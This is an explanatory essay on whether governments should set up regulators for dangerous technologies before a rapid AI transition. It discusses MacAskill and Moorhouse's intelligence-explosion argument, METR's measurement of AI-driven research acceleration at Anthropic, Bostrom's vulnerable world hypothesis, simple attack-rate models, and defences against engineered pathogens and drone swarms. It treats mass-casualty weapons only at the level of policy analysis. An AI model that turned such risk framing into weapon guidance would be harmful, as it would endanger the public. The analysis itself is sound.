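# Setting up institutions to regulate dangerous technologies before a rapid AI transition

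## What a rapid AI transition is and what would need regulating

A rapid AI transition is a period of months or years in which AI-driven research produces what would otherwise take decades. It could bring better medicine and much greater material wealth, but also new ways to kill very large numbers of people. States control dangerous technologies mainly through standing bodies such as inspectorates, licensing offices and treaty organisations. The build time of such a body is the time it takes people to agree that they need it, give it legal powers, staff it and begin its work.

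The warning interval is the time between when decision-makers see a danger clearly and when many people could use it. Faster research shortens this interval but does little to shorten the build time, which depends on negotiators, legislators and civil servants. If the warning interval becomes shorter than the build time, a weapon can spread before anyone has the authority to control it. People who accept this still disagree about whether to build institutions early, on poor information, or to wait until the danger is clear. How much their disagreement matters depends on whether AI will speed up research that much, and on what a regulator would regulate.

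### Two objects of regulation

A dangerous innovation is a new technology, or a cheaper way to use an old one, that could cause mass death or comparable damage. Cheaper methods matter as much as new technologies because they can let a small group do what once took a state programme, even if nobody has discovered a new principle of physics or biology.

Governments could regulate dangerous innovations, or they could regulate AI systems: the models, the data centres that train and run them, and the companies that own both. The most capable AI comes from a small number of large companies, so a regulator already knows whom to inspect, whereas a weapon that AI helps to invent does not exist yet and could eventually be used by almost anyone. Rules on AI can limit the design of many future weapons at once, but they come too late if a model has already given someone a design. Rules on a particular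 weapon or its materials work however the weapon was designed, provided that someone knows about it.

In practice, AI systems and dangerous innovations overlap. OpenAI grades each new model against its own danger thresholds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November 2026 grades for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. The biological and chemical grade concerns things a person might make with the model's help. In cybersecurity, the model can carry out the attack itself, so the AI system is itself the dangerous innovation. The self-improvement grade concerns the model's contribution to building later models, a danger that no weapons treaty would cover.

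### The argument for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes the most explicit case for expecting a rapid transition. Its threshold for "rapid" is that technology advances as much within ten years as it would in a hundred at the recent rate.

They claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, comparing growth rates rather than amounts of research. Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers times their average productivity, grows by less than 5% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, and they estimate that it grows about 25-fold a year. That estimate multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a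 year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth for humans.

AI's growth barely affects the total amount of research while AI does only a small part of it. If AI systems contribute a thousandth as much as human researchers, and their contribution grows 25-fold a year, they will match human researchers in a little over two years. From then on, total research will grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one. They count this as happening when AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires.

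To work out how much extra effort a century in a decade would take, they use an idea production function from growth economics. In its usual form this is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. A value of λ below one means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other ("stepping on toes"). A value of φ below one means that a constant research effort yields a falling percentage rate of progress, because the easier discoveries go first ("fishing out"). With both drags in the model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. That is close to one doubling a year, and they round it up to 1,000. They then multiply by ten again to allow for the time and equipment that physical experiments need, which gives 10,000.

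Against this requirement they set two projections for the decade after AI draws level. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold in all, enough on their model for over three hundred years of progress. The aggressive projection adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement helps to produce the next. Effort then grows 25-fold a year, a hundred trillion-fold over the decade. They give such a loop roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress. (In their closing comparison the low end is ten billion rather than ten million. The argument needs only the smaller number.)

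The conservative projection is a thousand times the requirement, so the forecasts could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the argument would still hold. The argument is weaker in requiring AI to become able to do nearly all of the thinking in research, which no growth rate guarantees. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume the tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment rather than deriving it from data.

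### Why decisions would suffer

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such a pace would mean for governments by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts some seven months from its outbreak to the bomb. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

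MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the example, told this way, is not quite right. If everything sped up tenfold, including diplomats, history would run the same course in less time. The trouble comes from speeding up technology but not people. So they offer a second version, in which technology advances exactly as it did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The founders of the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and NATO finish their work within eight months in the first version, but in the second they have a tenth of the working hours for it while the physicists' results arrive on the original schedule.

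AI could help officials too, but in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he expects companies to hand work over to AI much faster than governments, which have to worry about data privacy, procurement rules and the legitimacy of giving political power to a machine. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could meet around the clock. MacAskill doubted this would come close to closing the gap, and agreed with Wiblin that even getting agreement to try it would take too long.

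The speed-up would also be uneven across the sciences. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for trials and particle physics for machines. MacAskill's extreme case is nutrition, where an ideal study of how early diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. Some of the delay is legal, because a company must put a new drug through human trials before selling it. Nobody building a weapon has to wait for a regulator's approval, so some of the harm from a rapid transition could well arrive before the benefits.

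### The objection from experiments, manufacture and adoption

The best-known argument against expecting a rapid transition comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (people and organisations taking up the products), and argue that each happens on its own timescale. Narayanan's slides of the same title give the example of a language model (invention), a code editor built on it (innovation) and individuals using the editor to make simple apps (diffusion). He stresses that the gap between models and products is wide.

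Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to lag decades behind capability in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions, organisations and regulators all limit how fast it can spread. They also doubt that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a good guide to economic impact, because benchmarks measure progress in methods and a model can pass a professional exam without being much use to the profession. On this view, governments would have decades to watch the effects of AI and adapt.

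MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of this. Experiments, laboratory equipment and factories complement thinking, so adding more thinking alone brings diminishing returns. But they reply, first, that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so advances in computing and simulation could sustain it even if medicine stood still. Second, where experiments are the constraint, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of researcher time on choosing the best ones and analysing their data, and investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Third, AI researchers would have advantages no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once. They also expect robots eventually to build factories and more robots, but accept that humans would have to build the first ones and that the start would be relatively gradual.

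These replies are stronger on experiments than on adoption. A hospital or a court will not reorganise itself in a year because a model has improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger case on the spread of AI through ordinary economic life. Their case applies less well to dangerous innovations, because most of the speed limits they describe come from caution, law and organisational habit, which bind people who want to comply with them. A weapon can also do great damage without wide adoption, since one group that can make it may be enough. The physical part of the objection still holds for such a group, which needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill that a design does not supply.

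### Evidence on the pace of AI research by late 2026

Until November 2026, the public evidence was against any doubling of the pace of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written in a public risk report in August that AI sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold and it called a higher figure plausible. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

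To check this, METR spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, using internal data and staff interviews, and published its results on 5 November. Its main measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR puts the broader speed-up in capabilities at 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR judges that they cannot explain why it has lasted.

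The finding calls for caution because it covers one company and well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks capture. Outsiders also cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

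Anthropic then changed its own position, telling investors on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. To meet it, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already met the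 threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind the acceleration are internal models that Anthropic has not released, so a government that watched only the public products could have missed much of the acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger rise in the productivity of the company's researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute and software improvements. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers improve software by having ideas and testing them on computers. If labour and computing for experiments count equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must have become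 four to nine times as productive. Because they find the easy ideas first, sustaining the new pace requires a larger gain, perhaps tenfold. She calls the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic staff using the best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold, but only in informal polls and interviews.

If Cotra is roughly right, the objection about experiments is valid but not decisive, since a tenfold gain in labour did speed up progress, but only twofold. Applying her square-root relation to technology in general gives a rough test of the century-in-a-decade argument. With equipment held constant, a 1,000-fold rise in research input would require a million-fold rise in thinking. That is a hundred times what MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for, but still within their conservative projection. If thinking counted for a third of the input instead of half, it would have to rise a billion-fold,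 which only their aggressive projection reaches. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much experiments matter outside computing, which can't be determined from Anthropic's records on AI research.

OpenAI's measurements also show AI getting better at research, with much of the work still left to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Neither company claims that AI can yet do the whole job. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,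 wrote that today's AI cannot build its successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Forecasts differ widely. Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028. In 2025 MacAskill took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, but told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, did not share many of his views. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued against an imminent take-off in late September, before METR's figures came out. Some of these forecasts are about different events, so more than one could be right. For example, a laboratory might automate its own research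 by 2028 while hospitals and courts take decades to change.

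## How new technology could put mass destruction within reach of many people

The fear about doing a century of research in a decade is that it will turn up a weapon much easier to make than a nuclear bomb. Nuclear weapons are so hard to make that more than eighty years after the first one, only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known statement of this fear.

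### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this principle turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

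In that world Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing but doesn't say why, few will listen, and if he does say why, more people will know. Even if he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the government is hiding, some of them will work it out, and scientists abroad will discover it independently. Governments can't do much about the ingredients either, because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen. In the optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities, and governments enforce a ban on glass and batteries with informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

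Nobody in 1933 could have known which way the physics would turn out. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

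- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

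Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting more than a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by about 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in policing and government. He thinks even people who distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

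"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the "semi-anarchic default condition" (a world with limited policing and global governance), the "apocalyptic residual" (the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves) makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more harm per attack can be harder to use and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear device in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

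### A simple model of the number of attacks

Three quantities are enough for a rough model of this danger:

expected attacks a year = capable actors × yearly chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

A capable actor is a person or small group with the knowledge, materials and equipment for an attack. The table uses illustrative rather than measured inputs. It assumes that each capable actor has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in any given year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that the actors decide independently.

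| Capable actors | Expected attacks a year | Average wait between attacks | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10 years | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | about 5 weeks | almost certain |

Only the number of capable actors changes from row to row. Technology can quickly raise this number from thousands to millions by making equipment cheaper and instructions better, while human motives stay the same. The chance of success also matters, but it can rise at most tenfold, from 10% to 100%.

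The level of risk depends just as much on the chance that a capable actor tries, which is the hardest of the three to estimate. If that chance were one in a billion a year, even 100 million capable actors would produce only one attack a century. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this is a share of people, not a yearly rate. Treating one in a million as a yearly rate would give ten attacks a year. If each of those people made one attempt in fifty years, the yearly chance would be one in 50 million, and there would be one attack every five years.

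The formula also leaves out how much harm each attack does. Ten attacks a year that killed a million people each would take 120 years to kill 15% of a population of eight billion, although the economy might collapse much sooner. A single successful attack with a pathogen that killed billions would cross Bostrom's threshold.

Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk of devastation from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, even though halving everyone's chance of trying halves the number of attacks in the formula. The difference comes from uncertainty about severity, since nobody knows whether the next black ball would let one person kill a million people or a billion. Over so wide a range, halving the number of attackers would seldom determine whether there are enough to devastate civilisation.

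### Sotos's model

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses similar arithmetic to ask how long a civilisation can last once many of its members could end it. John Sotos, a physician, was partly trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. His model has E entities, each with the same yearly chance P of triggering the end, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation is still standing after y years is

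C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y)

and the median survival time is approximately 0.7/(E × P) years.

The model has no separate term for success, so its P corresponds to the chance of trying multiplied by the chance of succeeding. That product is one in ten million with the inputs in the table, a value Sotos also uses in one of his examples. At that value, the median survival time is 7,000 years with 1,000 capable actors, seven years with a million and less than a month with 100 million. These results are so grim because the first use always ends civilisation in his model. It includes no failed attacks, near misses or recoveries, so it is best read as the worst case for a given number of actors.

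Sotos tried to base E on data for biotechnology. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. E counts only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and he puts today's figure at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He does not claim that the researchers he found could do this now, but he thinks a few new discoveries could make enough of them capable to raise E quickly to 10,000. With P at one in ten million, the median survival time would then be 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% within ten years. Sotos recommends that policymakers compare this shorter period with the time they would need to develop a defence.

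He also shows that if E, the number of capable entities, grows by only 1% a year, the median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190. E could grow far faster in a rapid transition. For example, if the number of capable actors in the attack model started at 1,000 and grew tenfold each year, within four years the expected rate of attacks would rise from one every 10,000 years to one every year. The chance of any attack during the first three years would be only about 1%, so governments would probably have no attack to learn from until the capability had spread widely.

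Both models treat people as interchangeable. Sotos points out that someone who learns a technique specifically to end civilisation has a P of one. A single such person adds as much to the expected number of attempts as a million average actors, so who has access can matter more than the number of people who have it.

### The route through states

A technology that is hard to obtain can also be dangerous if using it first gives a state an advantage. Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had enough protected nuclear weapons, notably on submarines, to retaliate after a surprise attack. Before that, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile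 launch. The side that struck first would then have come through relatively unscathed, or at least believed it would, and mutual fear could have started a war neither side wanted.

Here the apocalyptic residual plays no part, because leaders with ordinary motives might attack to avoid being attacked. The expected-attacks formula is little use for this case. The actors are few, and their chance of trying isn't fixed, since it depends on what each expects of the others. (Bostrom's typology also covers accidents that nobody foresaw and harms that build up from many small actions, like a much worse version of global warming.)

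MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid transition to raise this danger in two ways. A nuclear power with an effective missile defence could strike without fear of retaliation, and a rival might attack before the defence was ready. A leading power might also go to war to stop a faster-growing rival from overtaking it, a pattern known as Thucydides' Trap.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that a greater advantage for attackers does not always leave them worse off. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate one, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This offers little reassurance if even a quick war could kill hundreds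 of millions of people.

### Which candidate weapons would widen access

MacAskill and Moorhouse name four kinds of weapon that a rapid AI transition could introduce or expand. They say outright that the expertise and resources needed would fall for only one of them, engineered pathogens. How far the other three would spread has to be inferred from what it would take to make each one.

**Engineered pathogens** are the clearest case of wider access. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered disease could be worse. They write that without very substantial preparation, one release could kill most people on Earth. Because a pathogen spreads by itself, an attacker would not need anything like an air force to deliver it. Experiments are needed to establish how much AI has already lowered the barriers to making one,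 and hands-on laboratory skill may remain one of the larger ones.

**Drone swarms** would mainly make states more powerful, at least at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine insect-sized armed drones, so small that one for every person alive would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Making billions of them would take an industrial base, though a government might be able to hide it. A group that could buy or build a few thousand capable drones might also kill many people, but this would be closer to "moderately easy nukes" than to a pathogen, since the harm would grow only with the number of drones.

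**Larger nuclear arsenals** would increase only the power of states, and the number of people who could start a nuclear war would hardly change. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an industrial base many times larger than today's could multiply nuclear stocks by a similar factor. They think even a full exchange of today's weapons would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet, but that the risk would be much higher if the arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. More people would gain access to nuclear weapons only if somebody found a cheaper or less conspicuous way to produce bomb material, which is why Bostrom wants to discourage some research into uranium enrichment.

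**Atomically precise manufacturing**, the most speculative of the four, means building objects by placing molecules exactly. In principle it could produce medicines and computer chips, as well as other weapons on this list. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some version must be possible because living cells already make proteins this way. Its effect on access would depend on who had the machines. A few large, guarded factories would favour states and companies, but a cheap general-purpose machine in every workshop would widen access more than anything else here, because its owner might need only a design.

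Of the four, engineered pathogens fit the Type-1 argument best, and the claim that access is widening depends largely on them. With both pathogens and cheap molecular manufacturing, the weapon or the means of making it might copy itself, which makes small groups more dangerous.

### Doubts about the trend

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. People in technology often said it was getting easier for a few people to do great damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computers, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons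 through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

This is a good objection to the claim that access to mass destruction has been widening steadily, but it is weaker against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which does not require a steady trend. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosive power drawn in 1933. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen makes this argument about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He agrees that nobody knows of one today. But Admiral William Leahy, who had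 taught physics and chemistry, told colleagues as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen argues that Leahy was competent and still wrong because the possibility depended on physics that few people understood. He thinks that people are likely to discover recipes for ruin eventually, and that AI far more capable than humans would probably hasten it.

He admits that this is closer to an intuition than a detailed argument, and that it is reasonable to ask for more. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a feel for how much might still be undiscovered in the material world, which economists mostly lack. The most convincing evidence would be a workable route to catastrophe, but people who have thought of one are rightly reluctant to publish it. Public evidence will therefore tend to understate the danger if the danger is real. It would look much the same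 if the danger were imaginary, so the absence of such evidence doesn't support either side.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticises the urn image itself, arguing that invention is not a random draw. He says every technology grows out of others through development and testing, so researchers could map possible technologies and mark the dangerous branches in advance. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without knowing every part. Bostrom accepts that the urn image needs changing if there are clues to a ball's colour before anyone draws it. A map would help most with technologies close to existing ones, such as engineered pathogens, and least with surprises like the nuclear chain reaction.

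Hanson also invoked the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". He worried that extreme but very unlikely scenarios may be a poor guide to policy, since other extreme scenarios, such as a world government that turns tyrannical, point the other way. Bostrom concedes that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the surveillance and global governance that he thinks full protection would require. Hanson's warning is a strong reason to be careful about remedies, but it has less bearing on whether more people will gain access to the means of mass destruction.

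### The rarity of attackers

Very few people have ever tried to kill millions, so the one-in-a-million chance in the attack model might be far too high. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, an atrocity that, as Nielsen notes, did not threaten humanity as a whole. But attacks require ability as well as willingness. If almost nobody can carry out a mass-casualty attack, we can infer little from the low number of attacks about how many people would like to.

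Some groups have wanted to cause mass destruction but lacked the means. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly all humans in the 1980s and 1990s. Bostrom writes that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two organisations are too few to estimate how common such groups are, but they show that some people do belong to the apocalyptic residual.

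The chance that someone capable of an attack will attempt one may also depend on who becomes capable. Today a would-be attacker might need years of scientific training, and people who complete it have a career to lose and colleagues who may notice odd behaviour. A technology that removes the need for training also removes these checks, so newly capable people could be more dangerous on average than specialists. But many violent people are disorganised or impulsive, and would fail at a task that takes months of careful work even with good instructions. There are no reliable estimates of the size of either effect.

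Ćirković argues that experience can push people into the apocalyptic residual, so its membership is not fixed. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that resisting totalitarian movements would reduce the number of such people. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but his general point is sound, and it undermines the assumption that the chance of someone trying to cause mass destruction is constant. Imitation is another reason to doubt that assumption. Bostrom expects that after one city was destroyed, the idea would occur to many more people, so a first attack could raise the chance of a second.

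Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives could do enough to prevent mass destruction. With some weapons, a single willing person anywhere could cause it, and no deradicalisation programme could reduce the number of willing people to zero. He sees more promise in screening people in the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. This could allow time for other measures.

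### Whether defence would improve as fast as attack

Even a large rise in capable and willing attackers would do little harm if defences improved enough. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that in many kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so building the other half much more than doubles the wall's value.

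Their model of software flaws puts numbers on the pattern. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The expected number left for the attacker to exploit is

A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides hurts the defender until each has found half the flaws, and helps after that. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' findings are independent. If both used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

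When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, people could still regularly find flaws that automated tools missed. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity grade for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the tools have since become much stronger, but it doesn't show which side of the halfway point defenders are now on. With software, at least, a repair can reach many machines quickly.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever protect itself from missiles this way, because its defensive missiles would start to interfere with each other. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep helping the attacker. They find a complete screen against a drone swarm more plausible, because defensive drones could hover and coordinate their movements, but they call it far from certain. According to MacAskill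 and Moorhouse, attacking with a swarm is currently much cheaper than defending against one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, although pathogens are the strongest candidate for widening access to mass destruction. Sotos gives several reasons to expect defences against them to lag. Each new disease may need its own remedy. Defenders have to detect the outbreak, identify the cause, develop and test a treatment, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and get them to people before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide in time to use the defences they have. If defenders must prepare separately for every possible pathogen, they may never reach the stage at which more investment favours them.

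MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet light in indoor spaces, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems to identify and track new pathogens. The light and protective equipment can work against many diseases, so defenders have to protect a finite number of buildings and people rather than develop a remedy for every disease that someone might invent. This approach seems the best hope of getting past the stage that favours attackers, but most of the equipment would have to be in place before an attack.

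Whether a weapon could devastate civilisation depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen gives the example of a pathogen that would be deadly to one population but harmless to another that already had immunity. He also thinks there may be weapons no preparation could stop, such as destructive self-replicating machines that are easy to make. He sees little protection against those except keeping people from developing them.

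## Whether to build institutions before or after the danger is clear

Whether a regulator, like protective equipment, has to be in place early depends on how much warning the government gets. If it can build the regulator after the danger becomes clear but before many people can use the technology, it does better to wait, because by then it will know what it is regulating. Waiting is safe if

build time ≤ warning interval

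Otherwise the government has to start before the danger is clear, by at least the difference between the two.

### The timing condition in numbers

The figures in this table are illustrative. Faster technological progress shortens the warning interval in proportion. The build time is four years in every row except the last, where officials hurry and finish in three.

| Speed of technology | Warning interval | Build time | Latest safe start |
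|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 years | 4 years | 6 years after the danger is clear |
| 2 times | 5 years | 4 years | 1 year after |
| 4 times | 2.5 years | 4 years | 1.5 years before |
| 10 times | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years before |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years before |

In this example, waiting is no longer safe once technology moves more than 2.5 times as fast as normal, far below the tenfold speed-up that would fit a century of progress into a decade. METR's range for the speed-up in AI capabilities at Anthropic includes values above and below 2.5, but nobody has shown a similar speed-up in weapons. Beyond tenfold, extra speed barely changes how early work on the regulator must start, because even with no warning, a regulator that takes four years to build needs a head start of only four years.

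The speed-up could also begin after a government has decided it has plenty of time. Suppose the danger becomes clear today, ten years before the weapon is expected to be widely usable, and officials immediately start setting up a regulator, which will take four years. Two years later, technology starts to advance ten times as fast. The remaining eight years shrink to about ten months, and the weapon becomes widely usable more than a year before the regulator is ready.

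Starting two years before a danger is clear means acting on a forecast. The condition shows when it is unsafe to wait, but not whether a regulator based on a guess would help.

### Little warning, or none

Bostrom doubts that it is realistic to wait until a danger is clear and then act. The supporters of an international agreement have to explain why states need it, answer objections, negotiate a version that everyone can accept, settle the details and set up the means of carrying it out. One reluctant state can hold this up for decades, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Meanwhile, there could be little time between everyone seeing the danger and the last moment for protective measures. The measures could even have to be in place before most people believe in the danger. This could happen if the danger is easy to deny, or if officials can't explain it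 without teaching people how to cause it. Szilard faces the second problem in the "easy nukes" story.

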